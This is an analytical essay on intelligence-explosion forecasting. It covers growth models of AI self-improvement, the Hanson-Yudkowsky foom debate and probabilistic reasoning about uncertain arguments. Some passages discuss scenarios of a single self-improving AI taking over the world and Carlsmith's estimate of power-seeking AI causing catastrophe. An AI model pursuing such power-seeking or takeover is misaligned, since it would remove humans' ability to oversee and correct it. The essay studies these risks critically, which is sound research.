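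The rate at which AI gets more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than any other input. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. An explosion occurred in none of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Better data on this rate would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs together.

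The calculation leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and including them could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out some ways AI might do better than people. An AI with better judgement than any human about which experiments to run would count only as a more efficient researcher. The capability estimate depends on 96 test tasks, which may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory. Ability at ordinary tasks also may not carry over to research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents can keep getting better at their tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. If that is common, research effort will rise more slowly than A, and progress is more likely to fade.

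### Why acceleration need not lead to infinity

When r is above 1, the growth equation makes A infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone who works on these models expects this to happen. Ord shows that the infinity comes from treating feedback as continuous, as though each small gain immediately helped produce the next.

In practice, a gain can't be put to use until the current cycle of improvement finishes. In the worked example with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the sixth doubling takes three months and the tenth takes 1.7 months. Training a new model took about three months in 2025. Doublings after the sixth would therefore have to finish in less time than it takes to train the model that puts the earlier gains to use.

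Suppose the generation time stays at three months but the gains grow, so that the first cycle multiplies A by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, A has grown almost 33,000-fold. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date because any period contains a limited number of cycles, each of which adds a limited amount.

A can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case, in which AIs double the speed of computers through their research and then run on the faster machines. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, for a total of four years. But if the cycles shrink only to a half, a third, a quarter of the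 first, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and A remains finite at any finite time.

Ord proves that, when improvement comes in separate cycles, A becomes infinite in a finite time only if the cycle lengths add up to a finite total and A has no upper limit. If both conditions hold, this happens even if each cycle adds the same fixed amount. If the cycles can't keep getting shorter, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds.

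Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The quickest cycles, in which an AI agent revises the software that organises its own work, soon yield little if the underlying model stays the same. Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress would go through several stages. At first, software improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth accelerates. When they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until the software approaches some limit and growth levels off.

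This makes evidence of acceleration harder to interpret. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite on every date. In the simple growth equation, by contrast, rising growth rates always lead to a singularity. AI progress also doesn't have to accelerate continuously to be dangerous. As Ord notes, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

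### Physical limits

A fixed number of chips with a fixed supply of energy can do only a finite amount of work, so every version of the process must eventually stop. An intelligence explosion could stop well below the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. Ord mentions that the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best possible program on the same hardware. AI might also lack data about skills that people have never written down.

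A simple way to include a limit is to add a brake to the equation that is tiny at first. For exponential growth at rate c with a ceiling of M, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = cA × (1 − A/M)

If M is 1,000, the brake reduces growth by 0.1% when A is 1, by 1% when A is 10, and by half when A is 500. Growth stops when A reaches 1,000. Someone who measured progress only while A rose from 1 to 10 would find almost perfect exponential growth and could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000 or a million. They would have the same difficulty locating the ceiling if growth were accelerating.

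### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who expect an intelligence explosion have assumed sustained acceleration without showing that it will happen. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that AI may approach the human level. For AI to get from there to the level Chalmers called AI++, growth would have to stay very fast while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18.

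Rapid growth often slows down. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the history of world population, which implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth later slowed, and the world has a little over eight billion people. Thorstad argues that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person likewise tells us little about the returns after many rounds of improvement, because it concerns one moment at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements.

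Thorstad also relies on evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued only because companies put far more people and money into research.

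But r can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find, because the growth equation already includes falling research productivity through β. Over the 43 years covered by the chip figures, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. If productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace stayed the same, research effort must have grown about eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, so by this measure r was about 5. AI software may have different returns, and people had to supply the extra effort in chip research because chips did not design their successors.

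Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in Elo ratings of chess strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ord explains that a steady rise in Elo is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Thorstad can fairly reply that believers in an explosion still have to say which scale measures the ability to improve AI. Models based on efficiency avoid that problem only because they include the number of AI researchers but not how intelligent they are.

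Modelers therefore have a partial answer to Thorstad, because they estimate r from data instead of simply assuming that progress will accelerate. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1. But the modelers also assume that a value of r from one period will hold for many later doublings, which is the step Thorstad questions. Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad on this point. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the returns at every future level of A, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude one unless we already know the form of the equation. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and would add other evidence, such as whether the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall.

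The objection is strongest against predictions that AI will soon be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, because these depend on high returns at levels of ability nobody has observed. It is weaker against a prediction that software progress will accelerate over the next few doublings, where conditions are closer to those researchers have measured.

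## Can an abstract theory of optimisation predict what real AI systems will do?

Forecasts based on r extend a measured trend into conditions where nobody has measured it. Another way to predict is to ask what causes the trend and what would happen if the cause changed. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over these two methods in a long series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself, within weeks or even hours, until it is far more intelligent than anything else.

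Yudkowsky based his case on a theory of optimisation, by which he meant any process that hits a small target in a huge space of possibilities. Rearranging the atoms of a car at random would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, but natural selection and human designers can both produce things that improbable. Yudkowsky argued that throughout history the optimiser had hardly changed while its products improved. People know far more than the first farmers did, for example, but have much the same brains. An AI that rewrote itself would be both optimiser and product, so each improvement would also help it find the next.

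Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Hanson's case for tested abstractions

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the abstract,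 Engelbart's project was a tight loop of self-improvement with a long head start. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI. He thought Engelbart had failed because too little of the team's work quickly improved its ability to produce more. Both explanations fit the facts, a common problem with single cases.

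Hanson's rule was to test an abstraction on familiar cases before applying it to unfamiliar ones. You can work out how hard a hammer will hit from its length and head mass, and whether to hold it up in a lightning storm from its length and conductivity. People trust such descriptions because they have worked for other objects. New abstractions are easy to invent but hard to test on unfamiliar subjects, where there is little to check them against. For AI, Hanson relied most on the economics of growth, whose concepts hundreds of researchers had tested against data for decades.

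In Hanson's account, history contains a few sudden jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump was likely within a century. It would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would have a doubling time of between a week and a month. He put the probability that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Hanson therefore also expected a very large acceleration, but he doubted that it would be confined to one project.

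Hanson was also suspicious of an argument that Yudkowsky often used. It held that self-improvement would almost always either fizzle out or explode, because steady progress at a human pace would require the difficulty of each step to rise by just the right amount. Hanson imagined a start-up reasoning the same way. It examines many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them grow either very slowly or very fast. Since fast growth would bring in billions, it concludes that it is a great investment even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1%. Investors rightly ignore this argument, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google had done it. Hanson accepted that explosive growth happens, but said that being able to model an explosion is little evidence that one will occur.

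### Yudkowsky's case for looking at causes

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law that continued along the same curve past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. But chips improve because engineers work on them. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, and thought a million times faster than people, it would be strange for the next generation of chips to still take them eighteen months.

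Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. They had accurately measured a trade-off between inflation and unemployment in years when the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the trade-off no longer held because it had depended on the earlier policy.

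In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky distinguished three situations. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket in advance because they understand every part precisely. For a project that resembles many earlier ones, the best guide is how long those took, since people who plan in detail tend to be too optimistic. When something has a new kind of cause, neither method works well. He thought the best approach then was to work out what the causes would do and draw loose conclusions, only where the arguments strongly favoured one side. For example, he was willing to say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

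This is a reasonable answer to Kurzweil's graph but a much weaker one to Hanson. "Faster than before" describes both an economy that doubles every month and a machine that takes over the world in a week. The two men agreed that change would speed up, but a method that predicts only the direction of change can't settle their disagreement about how fast it would be and how far one project could get ahead of the rest.

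Hanson tried to derive a more definite prediction from the theory. If changes to the optimiser matter most, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. The record did not fit this prediction well. For instance, writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming.

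Yudkowsky said it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions, and he objected to the measure. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting, and the supply of prey is fixed, the wolf population will fall as the new wolves take over. Population is therefore a poor guide to how well natural selection is working. The point about wolves is fair, but it left his theory with very little that anyone could check. Hanson replied that if the theory did not connect to the historical record, he hoped it connected to other data.

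Hanson's rule also has a gap. Yudkowsky asked him whether Moore's law would have followed the same course if the computers of 1970 could have run researchers as able as people. Hanson pointed to his own model, built from standard growth economics. Yudkowsky objected that it took Moore's law as given and left out minds that think faster than people, and he asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a tested model before it became an untested one. Hanson answered that the simplest standard models combine the number, speed and training of workers into a single quantity of labour. But those models were tested on workers who all think at about the same speed.

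People who compare AI with past cases also choose different cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky mentions an online critic who chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which has come true. Choosing between these comparisons requires some view of what causes growth, so Hanson could not entirely avoid causal reasoning.

### What the step from chimpanzee to human can show

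Yudkowsky's main evidence that putting more resources into intelligence produces worthwhile gains came from human evolution. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA, yet no number of chimpanzees could replace one engineer. You could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

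In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors by blind trial, and worked in much the same way throughout.
2. It did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
3. Better brains therefore did not become drastically harder to find on the way to human intelligence.
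4. An AI improving itself would apply more effort as it became more able, whereas natural selection did not get better at its work as brains improved.
5. Human intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling. Neurons are very slow compared with transistors, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

The fossils do support the second step. Each of those two stages took very roughly two million years. If the second had been ten times as hard as the first, it would have taken about twenty million.

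Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI without outside help would either get stuck or break through into a fast explosion, with only a narrow band of cases in between. The growth equation from the economic models shows how strong the evidence for this would have to be. If constant selection improved brains by the same amount every million years, β equals 1 in the equation. If effort now rises in proportion to ability, and λ is also 1, then r is exactly 1 and the result is steady exponential growth. Yudkowsky's own illustration is a bond, which likewise pays a fixed sum each year if you spend the interest and grows exponentially if you reinvest it.

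This equation produces acceleration only if brains improved faster and faster under constant selection. Yudkowsky thought they might have, slightly, but nobody can check this against fossils without an agreed scale of intelligence. He did not believe that such simple equations could describe a real self-improving AI. Exponential growth with a doubling time of one day would be explosive enough for most purposes, but we cannot work out the doubling time from the history of the brain.

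The case does refute the claim that each step up in general intelligence must always require many times the resources of the last. It also shows that a process with no foresight can get from something like a chimpanzee to a human being. It can't show what happens above the human level, where there are no examples, or how hard the same steps are for engineers working on software. Hanson thought a fourfold difference in brain size was far too little to rule out diminishing returns. He also did not accept that the visible faults in human thinking make large improvements easy, since a person can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

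Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may instead come from thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, which a slightly better brain made possible. Once our ancestors could pass on knowledge through language, each generation could start from what the last had learned. That would be a one-time gain, and an AI trained on human writing has already had most of it.

Yudkowsky lists this complication and two others. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, so progress could have stayed steady even as further gains became harder. And people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't infer much about how hard that was from the fact that it happened here.

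### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In September 2021, during the deep-learning boom, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long written conversation. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had focused too much on one very powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and too little on how messy even good abstractions become in the real world. Ngo was persuaded that AI would make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

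Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake but described it differently. He said that everyone knows the world is messy, and that this doesn't help you predict events unless you can say which way the mess will push them. He compared his mistake to preparing a start-up for the exciting problem of serving a million users, when it will fail much sooner because it can't hire enough programmers. In 2008 he had chosen self-improvement as his strongest argument against Hanson and overlooked a duller possibility, that developers could get powerful AI by running fairly simple methods on enormous numbers of chips. In his view, the argument was still right about self-improvement, but something else happened first.

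Ngo thought this was mostly a difference of wording. To predict the future from an abstraction, you have to assume that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and the forecast fails if that assumption is false. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said he had learned to state such assumptions openly. Ngo also thought the effect of surprises was predictable, since they tend to make any one abstraction matter less. If someone had told them in 2008 that a revolution in AI was coming, without saying what kind, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject.

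Yudkowsky added that he had always presented self-improvement as how a sufficiently capable AI would far surpass people, not how AI would reach the human level. His posts from 2008 only partly support this. In one path he described, which he called the major nightmare scenario, a mind less intelligent than its programmers improves itself to the level of a very smart person and then far beyond. But he also allowed that programmers might do most of the work up to the human level.

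### Must a deep theory make successful predictions?

Ngo then pressed Yudkowsky on what a different abstraction, expected utility theory, had successfully predicted. In this theory, an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky's fears about advanced AI rested partly on his belief that any sufficiently capable system would choose in roughly this way.

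Yudkowsky answered that a theory this basic rarely makes new predictions, because people already know from common sense what it predicts. The theory of evolution predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone knew that already, but without evolution there is no particular reason to expect animals to enjoy sex rather than rolling down hills. In the same way, expected utility theory predicts that people who want money will look for a way around a rule that stops them making it. There were only two examples of general optimisers to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and he preferred to reason from them as well as he could.

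Ngo found the lack of predictions more worrying because there were so few examples. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and the best protection anyone has found is to make predictions that could fail. Simple theories can pass this test. Probability theory, for example, led to the central limit theorem, which shows that the average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve even when the individual measurements do not. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could count every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a success, which seemed to him too easy.

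He is right that known facts can support a theory, provided the theory rules out other facts that might have been true. But as Ngo pointed out, the dispute was about whether he had correctly derived his conclusions about AI. When you already know the answer, it is hard to tell whether you derived it from the theory or adjusted your reasoning to reach it. A prediction made in advance therefore tests how well someone applies the theory, as well as the theory itself.

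Even a theory with an excellent record can fail when applied to a new case. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to calculate, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and it was Einstein's theory of gravity that explained the anomaly.

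Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has to guess which way is north, and who should be less confident than someone with a map. That seems a sensible standard, but it is hard to see how he applied it when, earlier in the conversation, he had put the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity at less than 10%. Much of that pessimism came from a belief that people were too unprepared to use such a development, but the forecast was still confident given the uncertainty he described.

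### How the 2008 predictions turned out

By late 2026 there is enough evidence to check several claims from the debate. AI has improved for more than a decade, largely because developers have used more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Neither man foresaw this. Hanson's summary of their common ground named two feasible routes to machine intelligence, writing it by hand and emulating human brains in software. It did not include training a neural network on vast amounts of text.

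Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. He considered it unlikely that researchers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without much self-improvement, and said it would count against him to some degree if they did. AI has followed roughly that path, so by his own standard it counts against him. Hanson's picture of gradual progress across an industry fits better, but he also guessed that brain emulation would come first, in two to six decades. That guess looks wrong, although its earliest date is still two years away, because nobody is close to emulating a human brain and AI already does much of the work he expected emulations to do.

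Hanson predicted competition more accurately than Yudkowsky. He imagined many developers who used similar architectures, shared much of their content and competed for customers, which would make it hard for any one of them to leap far ahead. Yudkowsky expected rival designs to differ so much that improvements would be hard to transfer between them. Companies in the United States and China now release models of similar ability within months of each other. Most of these models are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, and they learn from much of the same public text.

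We learn less from this about a sudden takeover by one AI. Hanson put the probability of such a takeover at no more than 1%, and the lowest figure he attributed to Yudkowsky was about 10%. If it never happens, the odds in favour of Hanson's view would therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.1, or about 2 if Yudkowsky's real figure was 50%.

Predictions about how machines would acquire knowledge have a mixed record. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to want its contents. Yudkowsky called it hopeless because he saw intelligence as the ability to learn, not a store of sentences. Language models picked up common sense from ordinary text, without Cyc. Yudkowsky also argued that a system with human-like skill at one demanding job would have to be able to learn many others, much as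 an economy able to make toasters could also make light bulbs. Today's general-purpose models fit that argument well.

But Hanson's broader suspicion, that AI lacked knowledge more than clever architecture, has held up better than his confidence in Cyc. Models with similar designs became far more capable as they trained on more data. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does, whereas a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He could reply that these models are not well designed. That may be true, but then the amount of data they need can't count as evidence against his view.

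A specialised program has already reached a point that Yudkowsky associated with an AI on the verge of superintelligence. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes a typical explosion in which the AI becomes able to predict the structure of proteins, and soon builds its own molecular machinery. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had no general intelligence, and it did not lead to molecular machinery. Designing such machinery would take much more than predicting shapes, and Yudkowsky offered the story only as an illustration.

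AI now does part of AI research, which is the point at which Yudkowsky expected the fastest stage to begin. Progress has neither stalled nor exploded, but people still choose most of the problems and judge the results, so this does not test what AI does without outside help. Yudkowsky did say that his theory rules out one outcome, in which programmers push an AI to the level of a very smart person and somewhat beyond, and its abilities keep rising smoothly without an explosion. The leading models of 2026 surpass nearly everyone in some kinds of mathematics and programming but do other work worse than a competent employee, so they have reached that level only in some kinds of work.

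The boldest claims on each side are still too vague to test. Hanson's forecast of a jump to an economy that doubles every week to month has most of a century left to come true. Yudkowsky gave no date for the start of an explosion. On 1 December 2008 he wrote that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, but ten days later he wrote that his argument would work just as well if the explosion lasted two years.

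## How confident can one be in a conclusion that rests on many uncertain steps?

A claim that nobody can test yet may still deserve some belief. In 2010, Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, started a LessWrong discussion about the Singularity Institute by asking its supporters where their probabilities came from. He saw a complicated set of estimates that supported one another but rested on no data, and called it a "castle in the air". He said the arguments might be consistent, but good fiction is consistent too, and no outside expert had reviewed them. Kruel criticized the institute but also gave it money.

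Kruel made the point more sharply the next year in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* He would not tell everyone to stop emitting carbon dioxide if the whole case for climate change consisted of essays by someone who had never studied the climate, arguing that people might be able to warm the planet. In 2011 the case for an intelligence explosion rested on little more than essays, unlike the case for climate change.

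Another participant in the 2010 discussion asked Yudkowsky whether each step in his reasoning was certain enough to make the conclusion nearly certain. Yudkowsky replied that his positive arguments were short, and that the long ones only answered objections, which people can produce without end. He admitted that the argument about recursive self-improvement came closest to being complicated, but he thought that even there it was enough to say that steady growth at a human pace was unlikely.

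In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky described a test for whether an argument needs every detail to be right. After working the argument out in detail, he checked whether he could still fit it on a T-shirt, for example by asking what happens to Moore's law if computers do the research. If he could, it probably didn't need every detail. The test is useful, but even a short argument can depend on many conditions. The Moore's law argument holds only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly and research doesn't stall for lack of experiments. To judge an argument, we still have to count the conditions it depends on.

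### Chains and alternative routes

A conjunctive argument holds only if all its premises are true. If it has five independent premises and each is 80% likely, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With seven such premises, it is 21%.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The arguments typically had four to seven premises. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, so a listener who multiplied the probabilities of only the stated premises would usually be too confident in the conclusion.

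A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to work. If there are three independent routes and each has a 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In a draft quoted by Kruel, Muehlhauser argued that an intelligence explosion is disjunctive because it could come about in many ways, as eyes did in evolution.

Kruel responded with the example of a trip to the supermarket. Mary will buy something if she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine, which makes a purchase seem very likely. But she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. If there is only a 50% chance that the shop is open, three independent reasons to buy something, each with a probability of 20%, give a total of 24% instead of 49%, and more reasons cannot raise the total above 50%.

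Brain emulation, a seed AI and an automated laboratory are very different routes to an intelligence explosion, but each leads to one only if improvements keep coming fast enough. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel doubted that they would, comparing intelligence to a searchlight used to look for unknown discoveries. If the discoveries lie farther and farther apart, a brighter light helps only if its reach grows faster than the gaps do. This is close to the question of whether r is above 1, which can't be answered by listing more routes.

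### When the steps depend on each other

Simple multiplication is correct only if the premises are independent. The general rule for two premises is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last term is the probability of B if A is true, which can differ greatly from the probability of B considered alone. Five premises that are each 80% likely could all be true with any probability from 0 to 80%. The probability is 80% if a single fact makes them all true or all false, and 0 if exactly one of them is false in every possible case. Likewise, if three routes each have a 20% chance of working, the probability that at least one works can be anything from 20%, if they all work in the same circumstances, to 60%, if no two ever work in the same circumstances.

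In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel argued that an intelligence explosion requires fast self-improvement to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building general AI, and that people must also develop general AI quickly. He gave no numbers, but someone who put each premise at 80% and multiplied would get 33%. However, anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so the first three premises amount to one. Putting each of the three remaining premises at 80% gives 51%.

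The last premise also looks unnecessary. Kruel included it because slow development would give people time to learn from small mistakes. That affects how dangerous an explosion would be, but an explosion could still follow decades of gradual progress.

### How to make any claim look unlikely

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, compared with 74% on prediction markets. Trump went on to win the nomination.

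Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than they first thought, and so more likely to pass the later ones. They also overlook other ways to reach the goal and are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. If a claim is 90% likely and someone divides it into twenty steps, each step needs a probability of about 99.5%, which sounds absurdly confident. Giving each step 95% sounds more modest but brings the total down to 36%, and a sceptic can always lower it further by adding more steps.

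The opposite trick is just as easy. Twenty independent routes at a modest 5% each give a total of 64%.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities had assumed success at the earlier steps. He also defended the method, noting that businesses routinely predict how many potential customers will buy by estimating each step toward a purchase, which he says works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can count how many people complete each step, and nobody has such counts for an intelligence explosion.

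One partial check is to split the same claim into different sets of premises and compare the results. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, with or without an intelligence explosion. Six conditional premises, with probabilities from 40% to 95%, gave about 5%. A version with three premises also gave about 5%, though Carlsmith admitted to being used to the first set of numbers by then. With low and high guesses for the six premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%.

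### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Careful multiplication doesn't help if the whole argument rests on a mistake. Argument risk is the chance that the reasoning behind a stated probability is itself flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include it with this formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an intelligence explosion is 90% likely if a particular argument for it is sound, but we give the argument only a 40% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, we think the probability of an explosion is 5%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 39%, which is much less than 90% but still far from zero.

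Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model that applies it to a case, and the calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

The same thing could happen to estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill's whole range for language models was above 1, but their central estimate fell well below 1 when they allowed for a shortage of chips. The range did not account for the possibility that the model used to calculate it was wrong.

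Argument risk has the opposite effect on a reassuring argument. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that total comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

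Physicists faced this problem when they assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One influential paper put the risk from an American collider, the RHIC, below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. In a talk described in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the chance that a later collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

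The safety case for the RHIC did contain a flaw. It relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or the Moon, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so as far as anyone can tell the original conclusion was right.

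We also need to allow for error in arguments that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Suppose someone argues that a shortage of chips for experiments rules out a software explosion. If we think the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and that an explosion is 20% likely if the argument is unsound, the overall probability of an explosion is 6% (30% × 20%).

A second argument reduces the doubt, provided it does not share the first one's weaknesses. A later study argued that any black holes produced at the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. It also argued that they would be harmless even if they did not, because dangerous black holes would long ago have destroyed dense stars that still exist. The economic models of an intelligence explosion are less independent of each other. Most of them adapt the same equation from Jones, so their agreement can help confirm that the algebra is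 correct, but it is much weaker evidence that the equation holds for a workforce of AI researchers.

### What to believe if the argument fails

The less we trust an argument A for an event X, the more our overall probability of X depends on P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound. This is usually close to our prior, which is what we would have believed without the argument. A poor argument is therefore a reason to move back towards the prior, but it can't make us certain that X won't happen. Kruel doubted that the probability of an intelligence explosion was much above 1%. If a sound argument would make an explosion 90% likely, even a 10% chance that the argument is sound adds 9 percentage points to the overall probability. To stay near 1%, he would need both a very low prior and near certainty that the argument fails.

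It is hard to say where the prior should come from. One old rule is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how we divide them up. Yudkowsky describes a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning a lottery, because either he would win or he wouldn't. He should have divided the possibilities by combinations of numbers, almost all of which lose.

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the speed of an explosion. He used a scale on which each step is ten times as long as the last, running from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe. The range between a week and a century is a small part of this scale, so he concluded that an AI that improved itself explosively would probably take less than a week or more than a century. But nothing makes every part of this scale equally likely, as a lottery machine does for combinations of numbers.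 Training AI models and building chip factories take months or years, so a time between a week and a century is much more likely than its small share of the scale suggests.

Past cases also support conflicting conclusions, depending on whether we choose the jumps in growth that Hanson described or the long record of failed predictions of a new world. Carlsmith took the second comparison seriously, suspecting that visions of the future of this general type are usually wrong. He also noted that most people who discussed the subject with him were already worried about it, which could distort his judgement.

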